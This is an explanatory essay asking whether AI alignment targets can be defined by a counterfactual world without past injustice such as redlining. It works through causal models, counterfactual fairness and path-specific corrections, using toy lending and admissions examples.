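# Can alignment targets be defined by how the world would be absent past injustice?

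## What is a target defined by a world without past injustice?

An alignment target is whatever the designers of an AI system want it to predict, optimise or respect, such as a label in a dataset, an objective or a set of values. Designers usually take targets from records of the actual world, which past injustices have shaped. Some researchers therefore propose taking targets from a corrected world, meaning a hypothetical world (or a dataset representing it) without certain injustices or their effects. The proposal combines causal modelling from computer science with an older argument in political philosophy about what a society owes the descendants of people it wronged.

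Suppose a lender trains a model on the files of past borrowers to predict from a new applicant's file whether that person will fall seriously behind on payments. In the United States, such files differ sharply by race. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found that the average credit score in 2020 was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans, on a scale from 300 to 850, although the scoring formula is not allowed to use race, income or address. Most of the gap comes from missed payments early in adult life. At age 30, 73% of Black individuals and 36% of White individuals had fallen at least 90 days behind on some debt in the previous four years, most often a phone or utility bill.

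One might suspect that the score is simply wrong about Black borrowers. The data point the other way. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell seriously behind over the next four years. The score understates the difference in repayment, so a more accurate model would widen the gap in scores. (This does not clear lenders of discrimination, as Bakker and colleagues note; other research documents it, especially where loan officers have discretion.)

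Income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35% of the gaps in repayment between groups. Childhood surroundings seem to matter more. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved at different ages, and they estimate that childhood exposure to a place explains at least half of the differences between hometowns. They also find suggestive evidence that something similar holds for the racial gap. Federal policy helped shape some of these places. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the worst grade red, which is probably where the word "redlining" comes from. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, found that the maps lowered homeownership and house values and increased racial segregation in later decades.

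None of these studies measures the whole path from housing policy to a missed phone bill in 2020, and the size of any inherited disadvantage is uncertain. If there is one, the lender's model predicts repayment well and also helps pass the disadvantage on. The lender uses it to refuse a mortgage that would have let a family move, and the family's children grow up in the place that made repayment less likely.

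This can happen even when everything in the lender's file is true, so the usual advice about cleaning data is hard to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things that designers might align a system with, including a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He argues that learning from what people actually do cannot settle which of these a system ought to follow, because people's behavior doesn't determine what they ought to do. Similarly, there is a true answer to whether a person will repay a loan, but a lender can still ask whether its system should act on that answer.

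### Three proposals under one phrase

People who want to correct the target often speak of "what would have happened without discrimination", but they can mean quite different things by it.

Some counterfactuals change the applicant, such as whether a model would have scored a Black applicant differently had she been White. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or ethics prohibits unfair treatment. Counterfactual fairness, the best-known criterion of this type, requires the score to be the same in both cases. This comparison changes the applicant's place in the segregated city and under its lending rules, but keeps the city and the rules as they were.

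Others mean a change to the world that does not change the applicant's race. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) ask whether a piece of evidence would still be evidence in nearby worlds without the relevant injustices. Their examples include the use of a ZIP code to predict creditworthiness. They expect that this would not work in a world without residential segregation or racial stratification, because ZIP codes now carry information about racially unequal access to wealth. When evidence fails their test, decision-makers should be more careful about imposing burdens on people based on it, but the test does not produce a new score.

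A third group wants to restore what people would have had. Robert Nozick's theory of just property includes a demand of this kind. Applied to housing, it means working out what house a family would have bought in 1938 if it had been able to get a mortgage, and what that house would now be worth to the grandchildren. This is a claim to assets, and a forecast of repayment does not settle it. The same idea can extend to preferences. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that children absorb habits of handling money from the people around them. They mention the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, a nineteenth-century bank for formerly enslaved people, as a shock that may have shaped financial behaviour for generations. An AI system built to serve people's wishes about banks would have to serve either the wishes they have or the wishes they would have had if that bank had survived.

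### Causal models and nearest worlds

Comparing these proposals exactly requires a way to compute what would have been. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. The knob and the gas supply determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays at high, because an intervention changes a variable's effects but not its causes. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been the case had something been different, such as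 "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare". To check it in the model, one makes the intervention and solves the equations again.

Here is a toy version of the lending case, with invented numbers. Let P be 1 if a discriminatory housing policy is in force and 0 if not. Let B be 1 for a Black borrower and 0 for a White one. U stands for everything else about the borrower's family that affects where it can live, and N for the resources of the neighbourhood where the borrower grew up.

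N = U − 3 × P × B + 2 × P × (1 − B)

Score = 600 + 10 × N

The policy lowers Black families' neighbourhood resources by 3 units and raises White families' by 2. The gain for White families is illustrative. Aaronson and colleagues raise the possibility that the maps helped some parts of cities while harming others, though they compared small cities with and without maps and found no sign that gains elsewhere offset the losses. The example follows two borrowers, one Black and one White, who both have U = 8. U stays at 8 throughout because the question is about these two people, not average ones.

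| | Black borrower's score | White borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world (P = 1) | 650 | 700 |
| Race switched, policy kept | 700 | 650 |
| Policy removed, race kept | 680 | 680 |

Switching race gives the Black borrower 700, the score of someone whom the unjust policy favours. Removing the policy gives her 680 and lowers her White neighbour's score by 20 points. If the 2 were replaced by 0, the White borrower's actual score would be 680 and both methods would give the Black borrower 680, which may be why people easily confuse them. Restoration uses the same equations to compute the 3 units of resources that she lacks and, perhaps, the 2 that he has in excess. The 680 is never a forecast, because the woman who applies for the loan grew up with 5 units and her repayment will reflect that.

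The equations give definite answers because someone specified them precisely. Where no one has, philosophers most often turn to an account associated with David Lewis. Roughly, to work out what would have happened if A, they consider what happens in the nearest worlds, which are the possible worlds where A is true and which otherwise differ least from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls this family of views arguably the most popular analysis within philosophy, but also the most criticized, with much of the criticism aimed at the notion of similarity.

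Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, grants that similarity is vague. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, we could say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Either answer can be right, depending on the conversation, but not both in the same conversation. Lewis thinks that for ordinary purposes we settle the vagueness in a standard way. We keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed change, let a tiny departure from the laws of nature (which he calls a "miracle") bring the change about, and then let events follow the laws. An intervention in a causal model works much like such a miracle.

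A nearest world without some injustice shares our history for as long as possible, with no large breach of natural law. Resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, even though a world in which the signal failed in the wire would look far more like ours today. So a nearest world without the injustice may be very unlike the present one.

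### What "without redlining" leaves open

Now apply this to the lender. Someone proposes to train its model on repayment as it would have been without redlining. Which facts go?

The obvious candidates are the HOLC's maps, which covered 239 cities. Aaronson and colleagues compared differences across HOLC boundaries with differences across other boundaries where race and housing had followed the same patterns before the maps. They estimate that, from 1950 to 1980, the maps account for 15 to 30% of the gap in homeownership between the lowest-graded neighbourhoods and those one grade up, and about 40% of the gap in house values. Without the maps, much of both gaps would remain, as would the other factors the study lists: restrictive covenants (clauses in deeds that barred sales to Black buyers, among others), zoning, highway routes and the policies of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA),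 another agency, which insured private mortgages.

The FHA may be the more serious omission. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022), which uses over 16,000 digitised loans from three cities, concludes that the FHA devised its own method of redlining before the HOLC drew its maps and changed little afterwards. From its first day, the FHA largely excluded Black borrowers and core urban neighbourhoods, according to the Chicago Fed's summary of the work, *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). In Baltimore, the study found only 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers.

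These results are in slight tension with those of Aaronson and colleagues, but both can be right because the two teams measured different things. Fishback and colleagues studied where two federal programmes operated, while Aaronson and colleagues studied what happened to neighbourhoods on either side of a line, through any channel, including private lenders. If both are right, a corrected world that removes only the maps still contains most of what people mean by federal redlining.

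One could also remove every racially discriminatory rule in housing and credit, but even that may not have the effect that proponents expect. Among White individuals whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income, Bakker and colleagues found an average credit score of 719 for those who grew up in Brooklyn and 629 for those from Indianapolis. Because both groups are White, racial exclusion is not the obvious explanation for the 90-point difference. The figures are for childhood counties rather than current ZIP codes, but they suggest that location could still predict repayment without racial segregation. The collapse that Loi and colleagues expect would then also require removing class disadvantage, or whatever else separates Brooklyn from Indianapolis.

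The target depends as much on the date at which the corrected history begins as on the list of injustices it removes. The NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) reports that Black households were already concentrated in distressed areas of Northern cities years before the federal redlining maps, which locked in an existing pattern. A corrected history that begins in 1935 would therefore include those neighbourhoods. They might never form if it began in 1900, but whoever defines the target would then have to guess at thirty-five more years of migration, marriages and business failures.

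Lewis's standard recipe supports the later start for removing a single act by a single agency, because that start preserves the most actual history. It helps much less with segregation as a whole, which was the work of thousands of brokers, lenders and councils over decades. His simple version works only for suppositions about a particular time, and he admits that it cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails". "If there had been no segregation" seems closer to that case than to Nixon pressing the button at a given moment. His fuller ranking gives first priority to avoiding large, scattered miracles. A world with one small change, early enough to prevent segregation altogether, would therefore seem to rank highest, but the ranking doesn't specify which change that would be.

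The modeller must also decide what to hold fixed. Aaronson and colleagues find that many effects of the maps fade after 1970, and they suggest that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the lending laws of the 1970s may have helped. Congress might not have passed those laws in a country that had never redlined. A modeller who treats them as effects of the injustice must remove them along with it, while one who treats them as background keeps them in a world without the wrong they were meant to remedy. Modellers can also make this choice without noticing, because a causal model holds fixed whatever it leaves out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about the oxygen around the gas grill. The toy model above has no variable for the Fair Housing Act, so its corrected score of 680 rests on the assumption that the score would be the same with or without the Act.

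## How does counterfactual fairness work?

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed switching an applicant's group as a test for systems that learn from records past prejudice may have distorted.

The exact definition needs five letters. A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on the applicant's file, and U stands for background factors that nobody recorded. Y is the outcome that the system tries to predict, such as default on a loan, and Ŷ is its prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every file x, every group a, every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′,

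P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(A←a′) means the prediction the system would make after an intervention that sets A to a′. The part after the bar, which is the same on both sides, specifies the applicant's actual file and actual group. The definition therefore compares two predictions for the same applicant, rather than comparing her with someone else who has the same file.

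### Abduction, action, prediction

Take an invented entrance test, with A = 1 for members of a group that faces discrimination and A = 0 for everyone else:

X = 60 + U − 8A

U covers whatever else affects the score. Suppose that in both groups it follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10. An applicant with A = 1 scores 62. Working out what she would have scored with A = 0 takes three steps.

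1. Abduction reasons backwards from the file to the background factors. Since 62 = 60 + U − 8, her U is 10.
2. Action sets A to 0 and leaves the rest of the model as it was.
3. Prediction solves the equation again with her own U, which gives 60 + 10 − 0 = 70.

Another applicant with A = 0 might also have scored 62, but his U would be 2, so his counterfactual would be different. In most realistic models, the file doesn't determine U exactly, so abduction gives a range of likely values. This is why the definition compares probabilities.

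A school that ranks applicants by X fails the test, because it would treat this woman as a 62 in one case and a 70 in the other. Deleting A from her file changes nothing, since X already includes the 8-point difference. Deletion can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and that members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than others. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone would overcharge the group, but it could correct for the group's preference if it also used race. The school likewise needs A to compute X + 8A, which equals 60 + U. An American lender that is barred from using race in its scoring formula could not make this correction directly.

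### What passes the test

A descendant of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. Since an intervention on A changes only its descendants, any prediction computed from other variables alone stays the same. Kusner and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and it gives the simplest recipe for a fair predictor. (Descendants are allowed too when the effect of A cancels out, as in X + 8A.)

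U is not a descendant of A, so any score that depends only on U is counterfactually fair. The school could report 60 + U, which scores everyone as if they had A = 0 and gives the applicant 70. It could instead report 52 + U, which scores everyone as if they had A = 1, so she keeps her 62 and everyone in the other group loses 8 points. It could also report −U and admit the weakest candidates. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that a constant score is counterfactually fair too.

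Accuracy rules out the silly options, but it doesn't determine whether 60 + U or 52 + U is the right correction. The criterion requires the same answer in both worlds without specifying which world, if either, is just. In the earlier redlining example, the lender passes if it gives both borrowers 650, 680 or 700. Only 680 corresponds to a world without the policy, and the definition provides no reason to choose it over the others.

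Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later described the criterion as a filter on information. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) notes that someone could build a fair predictor by flipping a coin. People decide beforehand what the predictor is for and which attributes count as protected.

Whether counterfactual fairness rules out the use of inherited disadvantage depends heavily on which attributes are protected. Changing an applicant's own race in a model does not change where her grandparents lived. A lender could therefore use their redlined address, and so base her score on the harm redlining did, while still satisfying the criterion. Kusner and colleagues suggest that designers who protect race should typically also protect the mother's race, where the model includes it as a cause of the applicant's race. Silva stresses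 that the definition never required this.

### Building a fair predictor

In practice the designer does not know U and has to rely on assumptions, which Kusner and colleagues divide into three levels. At Level 1 the designer uses only recorded facts that the protected attribute does not affect. This requires little causal knowledge, but few facts about a person qualify. At Level 2 the designer postulates hidden variables and infers their likely values from the file. At Level 3 the designer models every recorded variable as an exact function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs. The test example is a Level 3 model. The higher levels extract more information from the file but rely on stronger assumptions.

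The algorithm takes a causal model as given. For each person in the training data, it draws several plausible values of U. It then trains a predictor on those values and any recorded non-descendants to predict Y, the recorded outcome, as accurately as possible. Y still reflects any prejudice that affected it. Suppose some borrowers lose their jobs because employers discriminate against them, and then default. A perfect forecast of default would fail the criterion, so the algorithm fits the most accurate predictor it can from the permitted information. The alignment target is still what happened in the actual world, and the correction only limits the information the system may use.

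Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year average grades from entrance exam scores (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA). They believed that race and sex bias all three measures, so there were no usable inputs for Level 1. For Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable called knowledge, which affects all three measures and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3 they predicted LSAT and GPA from race and sex alone and kept the part of each that race and sex did not explain. They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

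| Predictor | Inputs | Error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Unexplained parts of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are only 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. The gap may be larger on other problems. Silva describes the law school data as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio, so even the full model had limited accuracy to lose.

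To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues needed to know how each student would have done with a different race or sex. They assumed that their Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to generate both versions of the students. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed but hardly moved when sex did, because the fitted Level 2 model has only a weak link from sex to the scores. Kusner and colleagues defend the procedure by saying that researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the assumed model is correct. That is reasonable for studying how an algorithm behaves on limited data, but it isn't evidence that the real students had a trait like the one in the model.

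The assumption that knowledge is independent of race is also stronger than it seems. If some students attended worse schools because of their race, they may have known less when they took the exam, and knowledge would then be a descendant of race. Knowledge stays independent only if it means something like what a student would have known after equal schooling. That definition already partly describes a corrected world, and no one has said what equal schooling would have been.

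### Why experiments cannot settle the equations

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. The basic reason, given in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), is that no experiment can both treat and not treat the same person at the same time.

In the entrance test example, even a randomized experiment couldn't determine the applicant's counterfactual score. Suppose researchers could assign A at random, which is impossible, and found that scores averaged 60 when A = 0 and 52 when A = 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The equation X = 60 + U − 8A fits those results. So does a model in which X = 60 + U when A = 0 and X = 52 − U when A = 1. The two models predict the same results in every such experiment because U follows a bell curve that is symmetric around zero. But if the applicant,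 who scored 62, had A = 0 instead, she would have scored 70 under the first model and 50 under the second, where her U is −10.

In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) uses the same device on a fictitious drug trial. A patient, Alice, takes a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5. If she had taken a dose of 6, her score would have been about 6.9 under one of his models and 12.6 under another, and data from the trial cannot be used to determine which model is right.

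It's not believable that discrimination turns the best candidates into the worst, but less extreme alternatives are. For example, the persistence that got this woman to 62 might have mattered less if her path had been easier. If the correlation between people's scores in the two positions is 0.5 instead of 1, her expected score with A = 0 is 65, with a wide spread around it. De Lara calls such choices arbitrary. We can't determine the correlation from the scores alone, but "arbitrary" seems slightly too strong, since knowledge of how people learn could make some correlations more credible than others.

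Some counterfactuals are more accessible to experiment than researchers used to think. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, start from an existing procedure that samples directly from one counterfactual distribution and ask which others an experimenter could sample from. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses their algorithm to sort possible experiments. That paper still classes the joint distribution of one individual's outcomes under two treatments as something researchers can assume but no trial can measure. The same is true of the correlation in the test example.

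Most current work accepts that researchers generally cannot validate the true causal model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which applies the criterion to language models, therefore aims for approximate fairness. Auditors can also use a causal model to generate files with the attribute switched, then count how many refusals become acceptances and how many acceptances become refusals. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes this method. The counts are only as reliable as the causal model used to generate the files.

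In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need for users to supply a causal model. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models and produced two sets of outcomes from each, one with the protected attribute's effects and one with those effects removed. They then trained a neural network to predict the second set from data containing the effects. Users give the network a new dataset and specify which column is the protected attribute, and it makes corrected predictions in one pass. On the law school data, switching the attribute changed each student's predicted probability by less than 0.05.

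This is convenient, but the method still depends on assumptions, which are now built into the range of artificial worlds the team chose for training. In all of those worlds, nothing causes the protected attribute. When Robertson and colleagues broke that condition, the network behaved like an ordinary classifier. Their law school test also took its counterfactual students from an assumed causal graph, much as the 2017 experiment did.

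### Is it just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Anyone with a list of predictions can check it without a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity.

The argument that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent has two parts. The first assumes that background factors are independent of the protected attribute A and that predictions depend only on those factors, so averaging over everyone in each group gives parity. The second takes any predictor that satisfies parity and defines the background factor U as its output. Changing A does not change U, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

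Silva objects that a number is not a background factor just because it is called one. Suppose the school reports how many standard deviations each applicant scores above the average of her own group. The woman with 62 is one standard deviation above her group's average of 52, so she gets a 1. The reported numbers now have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds, but counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation between the scores applicants would have in each group. If the correlation is 1, she would have scored 70 with A = 0, which is also one standard deviation above average, and the method is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, her expected score with A = 0 is 65, only half a standard deviation above average, and the method is not counterfactually fair.

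Silva is right about the definition. But Rosenblatt and Witter state that they consider someone who is free to choose the causal model, and in that case their result is a useful warning. Data cannot rule out many causal models, so a company whose predictor satisfies demographic parity can probably find a plausible-looking model under which the predictor is also counterfactually fair.

Silva accepts the other half of the argument, that counterfactual fairness implies parity, but only for the simplest models. The implication fails once the predictor uses permitted information that differs between groups, such as the grandparents' address. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out an awkward consequence in cases where the implication holds. In the 1970s, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had a lower overall admission rate than men, and a standard explanation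 is that more of them chose courses with high rejection rates. That result violates parity even if every course treats men and women alike. In a model without hidden common causes, it therefore also violates counterfactual fairness, unless the designer adopts a path-specific version that allows sex to affect admission through choice of course.

The two sides also disagree about what happens to individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school problem and found that two simple methods for enforcing parity had lower errors (0.919 and 0.921) than their Level 2 predictor (0.936). They then drew 40 Black men at random from the data and found that the supposedly fair methods ranked them in very different orders. Silva replies that methods which use different information from noisy data will naturally disagree, and that their "Level 1" predictor was the unaware predictor under another name.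 Both replies are fair, but an applicant's rank still depends on which hidden variable the school assumed, and she might want to know why.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) give the counterfactual student new luck, such as a different neighbour while doing homework, instead of the luck she actually had. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among students of equal underlying ability, which is stricter than parity overall. Their method ranks each student against others of the same group and ability, then assigns the average grade that students at that rank receive across groups. It needs no correlation between one person's two scores, but it does need a formula that recovers ability from the recorded data, which they assume is known.

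### What perfect fairness costs in accuracy

Researchers knew that counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy, but until recently they didn't know the smallest reduction possible. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate it for models in which U is independent of A and the file determines U exactly. They start with the most accurate predictor, fair or not, and apply it to the applicant's actual file and to her counterfactual file. The most accurate prediction that is perfectly fair is the average of these two predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population.

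Suppose that a student's first-year mark equals her entrance score plus luck, and that half of all applicants have A = 1. The most accurate prediction for the woman in the example is 62, and for her counterfactual self it is 70, so the fair prediction is 66. For numerical outcomes, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is

Var(A) × average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²

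Here the increase in mean squared error is 0.25 × 8² = 16, because every prediction is now 4 points off, apart from any error due to luck. The increase is zero only if the protected attribute makes no difference to the expected outcome once U is known. So perfect fairness reduces accuracy more where discrimination has had a larger effect on outcomes.

If only 10% of applicants have A = 1, the fair prediction for the same woman rises to 69.2 and the increase in error falls to 5.76, although nothing about her or the discrimination has changed. The weights minimise error, but it would be odd if what justice requires for her depended on how many people share her group.

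Zhou and colleagues also consider errors in the estimated counterfactuals. If the estimated counterfactual file is wrong by at most ε, and the predictor's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the file, then the average gap between a person's two predictions is at most L × ε. This is reassuring when ε is small, but no one can measure ε for real applicants. For the law school test, they generated artificial students from a model trained on real ones, so that they would know the true counterfactuals.

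*Fairness on Principal Stratum* (Li et al., 2025) responds to this drawback by applying the criterion only to people whose protected attribute has no effect on their own outcome. This seems hard to object to as a minimum requirement, but it would exclude everyone in the entrance-test example, where belonging to the group lowers each member's score by 8 points.

A lender that gives up this accuracy will make more loans that borrowers don't repay. Silva grants that a business owner who faces prejudice from customers may really be more likely to default, and that a counterfactually fair score doesn't change that risk. He suggests that governments or charities could share the risk so it doesn't fall mainly on the borrower.

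## How is a model trained on a corrected world?

A counterfactually fair lender still tries to predict what happened in the actual world, and only limits the information it uses. Other researchers change the target by constructing a whole corrected distribution, usually including the outcomes, and training a model on it.

In 2021, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell distinguished bias-preserving methods from bias-transforming ones, and much of this work relies on that distinction. Bias-preserving methods take recorded outcomes as the standard and try not to add to the inequality in them. Requiring the same error rates for every group is bias-preserving, because the records determine what counts as an error. Bias-transforming methods try to reduce the inequality itself. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, chose a bias-preserving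 standard for their study of how search engines and publication databases present male and female professors. The alternative needs a "perfect world" as a benchmark, and they doubt that anyone could define one across different value systems, let alone measure it. Their worry is fair, because every bias-transforming method depends on someone's description of a better world, though some methods derive more of that description from data than others.

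### The closest fair world

An applicant's gender might affect a construction firm's hiring decision by three routes: directly, through the number of children she has, or through her score on a strength test. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) would forbid the first two routes and allow the third, though they would judge a strength test differently for an accounting job. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels only along chosen routes, and they define discrimination as the presence of such an effect along forbidden routes.

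Calculating one means giving the attribute two values at once. Let Y be the decision and M an intermediate variable such as the test score. Y(a, M(a′)) is the decision if the attribute were a while M stayed at the value it would have had under a′. The direct effect is then a difference between two averages:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′, M(a′))]

With a standing for male and a′ for female, this is how much the hiring rate would rise if the firm treated applicants as men but they kept the scores they would have as women. A nicotine patch similarly separates two effects of smoking, because it gives people nicotine without exposing their lungs to smoke.

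The modeller sets bounds on the forbidden effect, usually close to zero. Many distributions satisfy them, so Nabi and Shpitser choose the one closest to the distribution of the data. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖p*) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p*(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of a record x in the actual world, p*(x) is its probability in the corrected world, and the sum covers all possible records. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the actual records become less probable under p*. In practice, a statistical model is fitted in the usual way, by looking for the parameters that make the data most probable, but any parameters that break the bounds are rejected.

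"Closest" has a purely statistical meaning here. For example, a hypothetical firm receives applications from equal numbers of equally qualified men and women, and hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The closest distribution without this difference has the firm hiring 50% of both, at a divergence of 0.020. A distribution in which it hires women at the men's rate is about twice as far away, at 0.041. If only 10% of applicants were women, the closest distribution would have the firm hiring 58% of both. None of these figures depends on what the firm would have done if it had never discriminated, which is what Lewis's nearest worlds describe.

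New applicants come from the actual world and their files reflect its injustices, so a model fitted to p* is not guaranteed to treat them fairly. Nabi and Shpitser therefore use only the facts whose distribution the correction left unchanged, and average over the rest using p*. They accept that this discards information about the applicant, but argue that this is unavoidable because using all the information "as effectively as possible" would be discriminatory.

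They tried the method on two datasets. The first covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They forbade the direct route from race to predicted reoffending and allowed the route through prior convictions. In the unrestricted model, changing a defendant's race from White to Black without changing their prior convictions multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race instead reduced it to 64.0%.

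The second dataset records whether 48,842 people had high incomes. Nabi and Shpitser forbade the direct effect of sex and any effect through marital status, which together multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Removing these effects reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Much of this loss may come from the averaging, because the fair model predicts from sex and background facts such as age and nationality. It ignores a person's actual education and occupation, even though the direct route from sex to education was allowed.

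The size of each effect can be calculated from the data if the causal graph is right and no hidden common causes prevent this. When hidden causes do prevent it for a forbidden effect, Nabi and Shpitser refuse to make the effect calculable by deleting arrows from the graph, a move they call "redefining success". They would rather measure the hidden cause, settle for bounds on the effect, or restrict a wider set of routes.

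People have to decide which routes are unjust, and a later paper on the same approach, *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), still leaves this to ethical standards and context. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, treating the route through prior convictions as just carries that injustice into the "fair" world. The same mathematics can also be used to increase an effect, and Nabi and Shpitser suggest modelling affirmative action this way, by requiring a larger effect of race along approved routes.

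### Choosing decisions as well as predictions

A decision based on a fair prediction can still be unfair. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) consider a child-abuse hotline whose staff must decide whether to send a caseworker. The hotline's records may reflect earlier discrimination, and a new decision rule may add more.

They correct the distributions of the protected attribute and the permitted intermediate variables, then look for the decision rule with the best expected result. They leave the outcomes unconstrained because a hotline cannot control what happens after a visit. As before, the rule cannot use a new caller's actual values for the corrected variables.

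Their main theorem is that the forbidden effects then stay at zero for any decision rule and any way outcomes arise. This seems too strong as stated. If an outcome copied race, for instance, it would still depend directly on race no matter how one adjusted the other variables.

In simulated data, the best fair rule had an average result of 6.1, compared with 7.2 for the best unrestricted rule and 4.8 for the decisions already in the data. Nabi and colleagues then returned to COMPAS and treated a high risk score as a decision to jail. They also had to choose a ratio for how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to jail someone. Both the fair and the unrestricted rules jailed fewer people than the scores implied when the ratio was between 2 and 3, and more when it was above 3. The fair rule narrowed the racial gap at most settings but did not close it, partly because race could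 still affect its decisions through prior convictions.

### The same rank in another group

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) make a stricter proposal in *What Is Fairness?*. They start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Who counts as equal depends on the task. For a loan, equals might be people with the same probability of repaying. They imagine a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome, and they count two people as equals if they would be equal there. They also define a version that permits some of these effects.

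That definition does not determine what anyone would earn in the FiND world. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) uses ranks to determine those earnings. Suppose a 30-year-old woman earns $36,000 and the modeller has chosen men as the reference group. The correction works as follows, using invented figures.

1. A model fitted to women predicts $33,000 at her age, so she earns $3,000 more than predicted.
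2. This surplus is at the 70th percentile among women.
3. The surplus at the 70th percentile among men is $4,000.
4. A model fitted to men predicts $41,000 at her age, so her corrected income is $45,000.

In effect, if a woman's income is at the 70th percentile for women of her age, the modeller replaces it with the income at the 70th percentile for men of that age. The modeller corrects each woman's other affected features in the training data in the same way, then her outcome, and trains an ordinary prediction model on the corrected data without sex as an input. When a woman applies, the modeller applies the same correction to her file before entering it into the model, but leaves men's files unchanged. Unlike Nabi and Shpitser's averaging, this method keeps the information that distinguishes one woman from another.

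It does so by assuming that women would keep their income ranking if the effects of sex disappeared. Suppose two women of the same age both earn $36,000, but one left engineering because nobody would promote her and the other never wanted to be an engineer. The method assigns both $45,000, although discrimination cost the first woman more. This is like assuming a correlation of 1 between a person's two entrance-test scores. Bothmann and colleagues therefore claim only "quasi-individual" fairness. The method also attributes the whole income difference between men and women of the same age to sex, so it assumes that their incomes would otherwise have had the same distribution.

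The modeller also has to choose the reference group. Bothmann and colleagues consider men, women or something in between equally valid for removing the effect of gender, and find that the choice mainly shifts everyone's predictions up or down. That shift matters a lot to a lender with a fixed cutoff. In the earlier redlining example, if U has the same distribution in both groups, the choice of reference group determines whether both borrowers get 700 or 650, and neither number is the score they would have had without the policy.

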